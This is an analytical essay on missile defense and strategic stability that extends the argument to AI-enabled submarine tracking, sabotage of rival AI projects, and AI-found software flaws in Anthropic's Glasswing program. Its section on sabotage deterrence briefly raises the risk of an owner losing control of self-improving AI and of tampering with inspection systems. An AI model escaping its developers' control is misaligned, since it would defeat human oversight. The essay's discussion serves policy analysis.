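Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, considered a much thinner defense, which the United States wanted against states such as North Korea. They found that the Cold War objections were much weaker here. A country with about ten missiles could not destroy the American nuclear force, so the two sides would not have the same fear of a first strike. Stopping even one or two warheads from a small arsenal could also save a large share of the people at risk.

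Defense One's *The New Missile-Defense Policy Won't Make Us Safer* (2019) warns that American defenses could encourage weaker states to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. Glaser and Fetter thought a defense would add little to the pressure to do so. A small state whose missiles are easy to destroy already has reason to use them early if its main aim is to do damage, and few states have that aim.

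Russia was a harder case. In 2001 it had more than 6,000 deployed warheads, but Glaser and Fetter cited estimates that a surprise American attack could leave it with only about 150. The Clinton administration had proposed between 100 and 250 interceptors. These numbers were close to those in the example of A and B. Glaser and Fetter considered a surprise American attack extremely unlikely and expected Russian countermeasures to defeat the interceptors. But they pointed out that the United States judged its own forces by whether they could survive a surprise attack, so it could hardly call Russia unreasonable for applying the same standard.

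The United States went on to deploy 44 interceptors, which can engage only eleven objects. That would have left Russia with about 139 of those 150 warheads, so the deployed system has threatened Russia much less than the planned one might have.

### Accidents and false alarms

A thin shield, which supporters often say would stop an accidental launch, could stop a single missile launched by mistake. But Glaser and Fetter thought most accidents would be larger. A false warning might lead Russian leaders to order a full counterattack with thousands of warheads, and a submarine crew acting without authority would have between 48 and 200 warheads aboard.

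A shield could also make false alarms more dangerous. If Russia feared that too few of its missiles would get through after an American attack, it might keep more of them ready to fire on warning, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and raised an alarm that activated President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase." Officials recognized the mistake in time, but if relations were worse and more missiles were on alert, they might have less time or be more inclined to believe the warning.

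Glaser and Fetter preferred remedies that address accidents directly. The United States could help Russia improve its warning network or give it data from American sensors. Both countries could also fit their missiles with devices that would let leaders destroy any missile launched by mistake. These devices would have to be very secure, because an enemy who learned the codes would have an almost perfect missile defense.

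### Whether leaders would gamble on 20 warheads

The calculation with A and B rests on the assumption that a leader would tolerate being hit by 20 warheads, which many supporters of missile defense doubt. According to Glaser and Fetter, even a crude warhead of 10 to 20 kilotons could kill tens of thousands of people in a large American city. Most American and Russian strategic warheads are at least several times as powerful. If each killed 200,000 people, 20 would kill four million.

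A leader would also have to trust a shield that nobody had tested in a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had many times as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy still looked for a way to avoid war. This suggests that the 2.4 percent threshold greatly overstates the temptation. Most leaders would not accept the certain loss of several cities to avoid a small chance of losing all of them.

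The reply is that in a crisis, a leader might believe the enemy was about to strike. The leader would then expect to be hit by 20 warheads after attacking first or 820 after waiting, and the shield would make attacking look less terrible. Both sides can therefore be right. A shield is unlikely to lead a government to start a nuclear war in calm times, but it could make an attack more likely once the government already thinks war is close.

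A shield may also prevent the crisis from starting. Moric, a critic of missile defense, accepts that it could strengthen deterrence by making an attacker less confident of success, as long as the attacker did not respond by building more missiles. Supporters also argue that it would protect the United States from coercion. A 2000 Carnegie Endowment commentary predicted that growing vulnerability to missiles would make the country less willing to defend its allies, and that adversaries would be "emboldened by American timidity."

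Glaser and Fetter answered that a limited defense would provide little of this freedom, because leaders who doubted it would remain cautious. Leaders who trusted it too much might take risks that left the country less safe. James Lindsay and Michael O'Hanlon, who supported a limited defense, responded in Brookings' *Limited National and Allied Missile Defense*. They praised the rigor of the analysis and noted that Glaser and Fetter also saw some value in defenses against small states, especially defenses that strike missiles early in flight.

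### Limits, sharing and a managed transition

The ABM Treaty of 1972 dealt with the problem by keeping missile defenses small. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* sums up the reasoning as "offense is good and defense bad." If both sides knew that enough missiles would get through in retaliation for a first strike, neither would gain by attacking. If A had 100 interceptors instead of 180, and each stopped one warhead, 100 warheads would still hit A in retaliation.

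The treaty also limited radars, because a large radar network takes much longer to build than extra interceptors do. A country that already had the radars could expand a small defense quickly, before its rival could respond. Limiting radars gave both sides more warning of such an expansion.

Glaser and Fetter argue that the United States signed the ABM Treaty mainly because it could not build a defense that would work against the Soviet Union, not because it preferred deterrence to defense. The treaty was easier to accept because neither side thought it was giving up much. But that also meant a side that changed its mind might leave, which the treaty allowed on six months' notice.

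Reagan proposed sharing SDI with the Soviet Union instead of limiting it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. Washington did restrict exports of much less sensitive technology to Moscow. Sharing the design would also have helped Soviet engineers find ways to defeat the system, so American officials would have had good reason to hold something back.

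Even a sincere offer to share would have solved only part of the problem. If both countries had the same leaky shield and vulnerable missiles, each would still have faced the choice between 20 warheads and 820. Sharing is much safer after both sides have eliminated most of their missiles, as Reagan sometimes proposed, or if the missiles that remain can survive an attack.

Other supporters of SDI wanted to reach that point gradually. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* recommended starting with partial defenses and treated protecting offensive forces as an equally important early aim. The order matters because, if A and B cut their forces to 500 vulnerable warheads each, a first strike by A would leave B with 100, and A's shield could stop them all. If each side instead put its 500 warheads on submarines that could not be found, 320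 of B's would get through. Governments would therefore have to make their forces harder to destroy before cutting them or building large shields.

Glaser and Fetter proposed a treaty with one ceiling covering both warheads and interceptors. If the ceiling were 1,500 and negotiators agreed that each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead, a country with 200 interceptors would count them as 100 warheads and could keep 1,400, while a rival with no interceptors could keep 1,500. The extra 100 warheads would compensate the rival for the other country's defense, but the two sides would have to agree on how well the interceptors worked, which the country that owned them would want to keep secret.

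Glaser and Fetter also suggested basing interceptors close enough to North Korea to hit its missiles during their boost phase, but too far from the launch sites deep inside Russia and China to hit missiles launched there. In Jervis's terms, such a defense would be easier to recognize as harmless. They still doubted that the United States, Russia and China could sustain this much cooperation, because each would tend to notice the most threatening part of any arrangement.

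### Did missile defense encourage Israel to attack Iran?

Defenses can encourage conventional attacks too. Jervis says Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. The antiaircraft missiles could only hit Israeli planes that came within range, but they protected Egyptian troops as they advanced.

Bermant (2026) makes a similar argument about Israel in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* (Foreign Policy, February 9, 2026). Bermant writes that confidence in missile defense "clearly shaped" Israel's decision to attack Iran's nuclear and missile programs in June 2025, because Israeli leaders believed they could absorb the retaliation with manageable civilian casualties. Another reason Bermant gives is that Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defenses.

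The mechanism is plausible, but the article cites no cabinet record, testimony or casualty forecast to show how much the shield influenced the decision to attack. Other factors could also explain it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had argued for most of three decades that only force could end the threat from Iran. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) emphasizes how fragile Iran's air defenses were and how important control of the air was to Israeli strategy. The shield may have reduced the losses Israel expected from an attack that Netanyahu already wanted.

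Bermant's other examples show that a defense can also encourage restraint. In 2012 Iron Dome stopped enough rockets from Gaza that Israel did not need to send in ground troops, though it did send them in 2014. After Israel and its partners stopped nearly all the roughly 320 missiles and drones Iran launched in April 2024, President Biden reportedly advised Netanyahu to "take the win." Bermant also suggests that Russia might have weighed its 2022 invasion differently if Ukraine had been better defended.

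Israel's defense in 2024 was less successful than Bermant's figure of 99 percent implies, because that figure includes slow drones. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, estimate that Israel intercepted about 80 to 85 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles that year, under favorable conditions. Israel did about as well in June 2025, but that war severely depleted its stock of interceptors.

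On February 28, 2026, less than three weeks after Bermant's article appeared, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This fits the warning that missile defense tempts leaders to take risks, but it does not show that missile defense was the reason. If a strong shield had been the main reason for the 2025 attack, the shortage of interceptors should have made Israel more cautious in 2026. A former head of Israel's National Security Council had warned in December that the country's defenses would struggle to keep up with Iranian missile production. Either the leaders trusted the shield too much, or other considerations mattered more.

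Iran's retaliation did serious harm. Defense Priorities, a research group that favors military restraint, counts at least 13 countries targeted and at least 18 American service members killed. JINSA's *The Missing Shield*, which argues for more missile defense, acknowledges that missiles and drones caused damage across the Gulf and Israel even where capable defenses were present.

Israel's wars with Iran are better evidence about conventional attacks than about nuclear ones. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israeli leaders could expect to survive the missiles that got through. A government that accepts dozens of deaths from an imperfect missile defense might still refuse to risk letting a single nuclear warhead through.

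## AI defenses that states would build against each other

AI could make missile defense more effective and also help a state find the weapons its rival hides for retaliation. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. A state could destroy every weapon before the rival fires it, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or stop the missiles in flight. They expect AI to help with all three but doubt it will make any of them reliable.

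### What AI could do for missile defense

A missile defense has to combine readings from satellites and radars, decide which objects are warheads and divide a limited stock of interceptors among them. Better software could greatly reduce the number of warheads that get through. Suppose four missiles each release one warhead and ten balloons, and the defender has 44 interceptors that each have an independent 50 percent chance of hitting. If the software cannot tell warheads from balloons, crews can fire only one interceptor at each of the 44 objects, and on average two warheads get through. If it can rule out 33 of the balloons, crews can fire four at each of the 11 remaining objects, and the average falls to 0.25.

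A learning system can distinguish a balloon with a warhead inside from an empty one only if sensors can measure some difference between them. It might detect a slight difference in temperature or wobble that engineers had missed. But if the attacker makes the readings match, or varies them at random, more computing won't help, because the sensor data won't indicate which balloon holds the warhead.

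Winter-Levy adds that such a system would have to learn from large, reliable datasets on enemy decoys, and rivals have good reason to hide that data. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it. This is a modern version of Parnas's objection to SDI's software, that programmers would have to guess what an enemy would do during an attack.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also argues that combining the sensor data would almost surely become computationally impossible if enough maneuvering weapons and decoys arrived together. That claim may be too strong, because an approximate solution might still stop most of the warheads.

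Time and distance set firmer limits. By the American Physical Society group's estimates, saving 30 seconds of decision time would cut the number of orbiting interceptors needed against one fast-burning North Korean missile from 3,600 to 1,600. Automation could save most of that time, but only by removing people from the decision to fire. Reducing the number below 1,600 would take faster interceptors, because they would still have to reach the missile before its engines stopped.

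AI might matter more by making the hardware cheaper. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment tenfold. If interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, adding defenses could become cheaper than adding missiles.

Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. Most of this is desk work. Even if AI did all of it for free, the remaining 31 to 51 percent of spending would limit the saving to a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove at least two-thirds of the cost of manufacturing, materials and launch operations. Pimpale expects some savings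 there, because part of the cost is engineers' time and parts could become cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

Even a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors might not be enough. At the American prices given earlier, stopping a $20 million missile that carries nine convincing decoys costs $2.8 billion. Interceptors at a tenth of the price would reduce that to $280 million, and software that also rejected every decoy would reduce it to $28 million. The two advances together would nearly close the gap if the attacker's costs did not fall too. Those costs probably would fall somewhat, because a country that is behind in AI can still use older models.

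An attacker could also bypass a missile defense. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a government could smuggle in small nuclear weapons the same way. A better missile defense might therefore lead a rival to hide bombs in the defender's cities, where they could also be stolen or involved in an accident.

### How tracking adds to the effect of a shield

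In the earlier example of two rivals, A and B, 340 of B's warheads got past A's shield after A struck first, because B had 400 hidden on submarines. If A had no shield but could find the submarines and destroy 80 percent of their warheads too, 200 would get through. If A could do that and also had the shield, 20 would.

Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missile defense is what makes a disarming attack viable, since some weapons will survive any first strike. The essay's plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Each would last five years, so at the Congressional Budget Office's average price of $22 million each, replacements alone would cost $440 billion a year. At a tenth of that price, they would cost $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford.

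Finding submarines is difficult because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. Navies build submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI system could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up surface wakes. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which might detect a submarine 200 meters down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow it once it is found.

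The attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at once. If it could track each of ten submarines 95 percent of the time, independently, it would track all ten at once only about 60 percent of the time. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, more than the shield in the example could stop. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long. Russia or China could also sabotage sensors placed near their coasts, or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. As a last resort, nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into large lakes. Fearon mentions Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

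Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on trucks. AI can search satellite images for them much faster than human analysts can, but Lalwani notes that their owners can hide them cheaply, for example by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks and moving at night. In peacetime these trucks mostly stay in their garrisons, so a surprise attacker would not have to search for them. A government that feared such an attack could send them out, but its rivals might think it was preparing for war.

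AI-assisted hacking could delay retaliation by interfering with the order to fire. An attacker could not rehearse this on the real network without risking discovery. Even if the interference worked, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it determined that the country's leadership had been destroyed.

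These countermeasures make a perfect first strike unlikely, but they take time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines. The tenfold figure is only an illustration. Pruet and colleagues write that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

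The US Navy held a temporary advantage for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks AI could give a state a similar advantage without anyone noticing. A rival can see thousands of new satellites or sensors, but not better software for analyzing data that the other side already collects. It might therefore miss a real breakthrough or prepare for one that hasn't happened.

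Participants in workshops held by the research organization RAND in 2017 raised the same concern. GovExec (2018) reported their warning that better AI targeting could lead a rival to rethink whether to build more nuclear weapons or even to strike first. As with missile defense, the rival might also prepare to fire on warning of an attack, which would make an accidental war more likely. The argument that missile defense is destabilizing therefore applies fully to AI for tracking submarines, even if the tracking never becomes good enough for a disarming strike.

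### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with superintelligence could develop weapons like these faster than its rivals could respond. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would threaten to sabotage the state's AI project before it got that far. They would start by spying on the project. Hackers or insiders could then steal the model, quietly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, the rivals could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

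Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Rivals would have reason to fear both that the project would succeed and that its owner would lose control of it.

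They compare this directly with missile defense. The superpowers, they write, recognized that missile defenses could upset deterrence and protected their "mutual vulnerabilities" with the ABM Treaty. They recommend similar "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their AI projects. They also consider fortification impractical. Building a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The chips would be hard to cool, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

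The fortifications would take years to build, so a rival that expected them to work would have reason to attack before they were finished, as it might with a missile shield. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a state which hardened its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions." They accept some security measures but want states to avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation.

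The Cold War also provides an argument for protecting data centers. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers were safer because neither could expect to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on the ability to strike first. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.)

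The disagreement is partly about whether a fortified data center is more like a protected missile silo, which gives a rival less reason to attack, or a protected city, which can free its owner to attack others. Fortifying a data center that runs hospital software would have neither effect. Fortifying one used to develop a way to find every enemy submarine could be more threatening than protecting a city, because the owner might use the result to disarm a rival.

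The risk of protecting data centers also depends on how suddenly AI's military benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits grow gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, since it can tolerate the other's lead. Protecting data centers would then do little harm. If the benefits arrive abruptly, the country that is behind might conclude that waiting would cost it its nuclear deterrent, and a fortified data center would remove its last chance to act. Mazarr expects gradual change, while Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could quickly leave rivals far behind. Each policy is dangerous if its supporters are wrong about the pace.

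### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states will not ignore a rival's bid for superintelligence but doubts that MAIM can deter one. Its main objection is that outsiders could not tell when a rival had gone too far, because AI already helps with AI research and its share of the work may grow smoothly until no human is needed. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow inspections, but a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

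MIRI also argues that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If sabotage spoils a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the essay's war games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress. The games are weak evidence because they reflect their designers' and players' assumptions. Still, a delay may not deter a state that expects to gain permanent dominance.

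Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM is weaker than nuclear deterrence in nearly every respect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and its source is usually clear, but a state may not know how capable a rival's AI is or who sabotaged a data center. The threat of sabotage may also lack credibility. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear war by carrying out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative, which they admit is risky, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack.

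Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these comparisons hold MAIM to the wrong standard. MAIM works by preemption, so a state does not have to survive an attack and retaliate, and sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who was responsible. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. They also say that an AI race would be dangerous with or without MAIM.

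The reply is convincing on attribution but less so on escalation. A victim that does not know who sabotaged its data center may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, but those efforts have already led to two wars. They answer the objection about delay by arguing that even a postponement would be useful, because it would give states time to agree on inspections. That is reasonable if states use the time to negotiate, but they might use it to build better defenses against sabotage.

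### Protecting models from theft

MAIM also conflicts with the need to protect AI models from theft. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a set of numbers that a thief can copy. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights from terrorists and criminals, but they also list stealing them as a method of covert sabotage. Better passwords, closer checks on staff and stronger encryption would keep out some foreign spies as well as criminals.

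A company can secure its model's weights against theft and hacking in an ordinary building, which a rival state could still destroy with a missile. But the rival would lose its less violent options, and if it wanted to stop the project, it would have to choose between doing nothing and using force. Good computer security could therefore make sabotage less likely to succeed but more likely to start a war if a state attempted it. Leaving models easy to steal would be worse, because a terrorist group that obtained a dangerous model could not be deterred in the way a state can. It is probably better to secure the weights and give rivals some other way to learn what a project is doing.

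### The argument for being first

Some people argue that a peaceful country should race to superintelligence because it could not defend itself against a rival that built it first. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," in which case a country that waited might never catch up.

Fearon thinks the fear is exaggerated, because even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power that could retaliate. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have struggled to coerce it on matters it cares about. LawAI, a legal research group, adds in a commentary that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AI does undermine deterrence, the danger will be grave whoever wins,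 because countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

This shows that winning the race would not make a country safe, but losing it could still be harmful. If one country is going to be able to disarm the other, each would rather be the one that can. RAND has studied the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries might be better off slowing down but each fears that the other would take the lead.

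A rival would find it very hard to tell a defensive project from a bid for dominance. Both would use the same chips and researchers, and a system that could design a missile shield could probably help design a way to find submarines. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A later government could break even a sincere promise. This is a severe security dilemma, because a state could put the same model to a new use within days.

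In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, disagree about whether racing faster would help. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that competition leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which is unlikely in a race that each side believes will decide its survival.

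A country that wants only to defend itself needs to avoid falling far behind more than it needs to be first. Mazarr recommends investing enough to stay close to the leaders, protecting infrastructure, and finding other ways to withstand attacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) also makes resilience central to national AI strategy. Rivals could tolerate a goal of rough parity, which both can reach, more easily than a goal of a decisive lead. A government's willingness to accept parity under inspection would also be better evidence of its intentions than a promise.

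### Limits that rivals could check

Inspecting AI is harder than counting missiles. In the same collection as Fearon, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognizable, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks. Their proposal could help with AI that controls weapons, but would be less useful for a civilian model that a government secretly used for weapons research.

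Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system inspect a data center's code and commands on site and report only whether the operators were building a dangerous new model. The inspectors would not see any secrets, but the host would have to trust that the system was not being used to spy on it, and the inspectors would need assurance that the host had not tampered with the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative. They also mention joint off-switches, which would resemble Buterin's soft pause.

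States could more easily limit things that are large and slow to build, as the ABM Treaty did with radars. The equivalents today are satellite constellations, undersea sensor networks and very large data centers. MIRI would set the threshold for a response even earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. These activities would be easier to monitor than an intelligence recursion, but the earlier threshold would also delay useful AI.

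Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but warns that the leading country would have little reason to sign. In Pimpale's view, arms control has worked only when it burdened both sides equally. Limits on AI-enabled shields and submarine tracking, like the ABM Treaty, would be easiest to agree on before either country knew it could make these systems work. According to Mazarr, however, American officials already assume the United States is ahead in AI and can stay ahead.

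## AI in the defense of software and networks

Most software defenses protect against thieves and spies and would not help one state disarm another. There is also far more evidence about these defenses than about missile defense, because attacks on software happen every day and researchers can stage more of them without hurting anyone.

AI has changed this work mainly by making flaws easier to find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Soon afterward, Mozilla tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The jump from 22 to 271 is good news for Firefox, but it also means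 that a clean result from one model is weak evidence about what the next one will find.

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. From April 7, 2026, it let about 50 organizations that maintain important software use Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. Within weeks, the organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers.

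### One flaw, from discovery to repair

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. wolfSSL checks certificates, the digital documents that show a website is genuine. The flaw would have let an attacker forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked real.

After a model finds a flaw like this, Anthropic adds it to a list of candidates. Usually one of six outside security firms then reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a correction, called a patch, and release a new version, which everyone who uses the program then has to install. wolfSSL's maintainers had patched the certificate flaw by late May, but devices still running the old version remained vulnerable.

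An attacker can get ahead of the defenders at any of these steps. Another model may find the same flaw while the first report is waiting for review, or someone may steal the report. Even the patch helps attackers, because it shows roughly where the flaw was.

Faster discovery can therefore hurt defenders even when they find a flaw first. Suppose defenders need 100 days after finding a flaw to review it, write a patch and get the patch installed, and an attacker would find the same flaw 200 days after the defenders did. By then, the patch is already installed. If AI lets the attacker find the flaw after 30 days, and the defenders still need 100, users are exposed for 70 days.

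Researchers who report a flaw have usually given maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company says different models increasingly find the same bugs, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. It will agree on longer schedules for software that operators can't update quickly, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, but if they miss it, publication tells attackers as well as users about a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

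### From 38,000 candidates to 629 patches

Outsiders can follow the open-source part of this work through a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
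| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. About 28,000 candidate flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the whole process, and in May some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, and 193 were still waiting to be reported. Anthropic's public ledger of findings gained only 15 fixes in the two months to November 2 (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

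Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. Neither number covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone. Nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries were less than two months old, so many maintainers had had little time to respond.

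VulnCheck's complaint about overclaiming is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but those firms had not reviewed 63 percent of the reports that maintainers received. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. The model also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings it rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for only 62 percent.

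These exaggerations are milder than the early claims about Patriot, and outsiders could check them within months because Anthropic published its counts and maintainers could read the reports. But false alarms still burden defenders more than attackers, because Stenberg has to examine every report in case it is real, while an attacker can try many candidates and keep one that works.

Repair goes much faster when the people who find the flaws also control the code. A company can order its engineers to fix something, which nobody can do with volunteers. In three weeks, businesses used a less powerful Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a larger number for Anthropic's own systems, but an "issue" there may be much smaller than a flaw in a public program, so the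 totals aren't directly comparable.

### How many flaws attackers use

Most known software flaws are never used in a known attack. VulnCheck counted 93,450 entries added to CVE, the standard public catalog of software flaws, in 2026 up to November 9. Clubic, a French technology site, reported later that month that the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the number for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

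That is reassuring about the average flaw but not about the number of attacks. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, attackers are using about twice as many flaws, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. The 2026 figure may also rise, since attackers can still exploit old flaws on unpatched machines.

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 cataloged flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

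### Removing whole classes of flaws

Repairing flaws one at a time is somewhat like firing interceptors, because each new flaw needs its own report and patch. A patch is easy to copy, but someone has to write it first. Defenders can avoid some of this work by making an entire kind of mistake impossible.

The best candidates are errors in handling memory. In older languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the space set aside for its data, or keep using space it has released. An attacker may be able to use such an error to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, either by blocking compilation or by stopping the program when one occurs. About two-thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, so rewriting old programs in these languages could remove a large share of the work.

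The wolfSSL library accepted certificates it should have rejected. That flaw was not a memory error, and a programmer can make the same mistake in any language. Memory errors can occur even in Rust, because it lets programmers bypass some of its checks in marked sections of code. The dashboard lists a memory error in Firecracker, a Rust program that separates customers' workloads on shared computers.

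Formal verification covers more kinds of mistakes. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do and then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A proof that wolfSSL accepts only properly signed certificates would have ruled out the forgery. But as Parnas argued about SDI, a proof is only as good as its specification. A rule about signatures is still much easier to write than a description of every decoy an enemy might build, because the defenders decide what counts as a valid signature.

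Rewriting software in memory-safe languages and formally verifying it have both been too expensive for most software, and AI may make them cheaper. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, mention a proposal to have AI translate code into memory-safe languages. They think formal verification of all software may become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but not for most others. A rewritten program can also contain new mistakes, and its users still have to install it.

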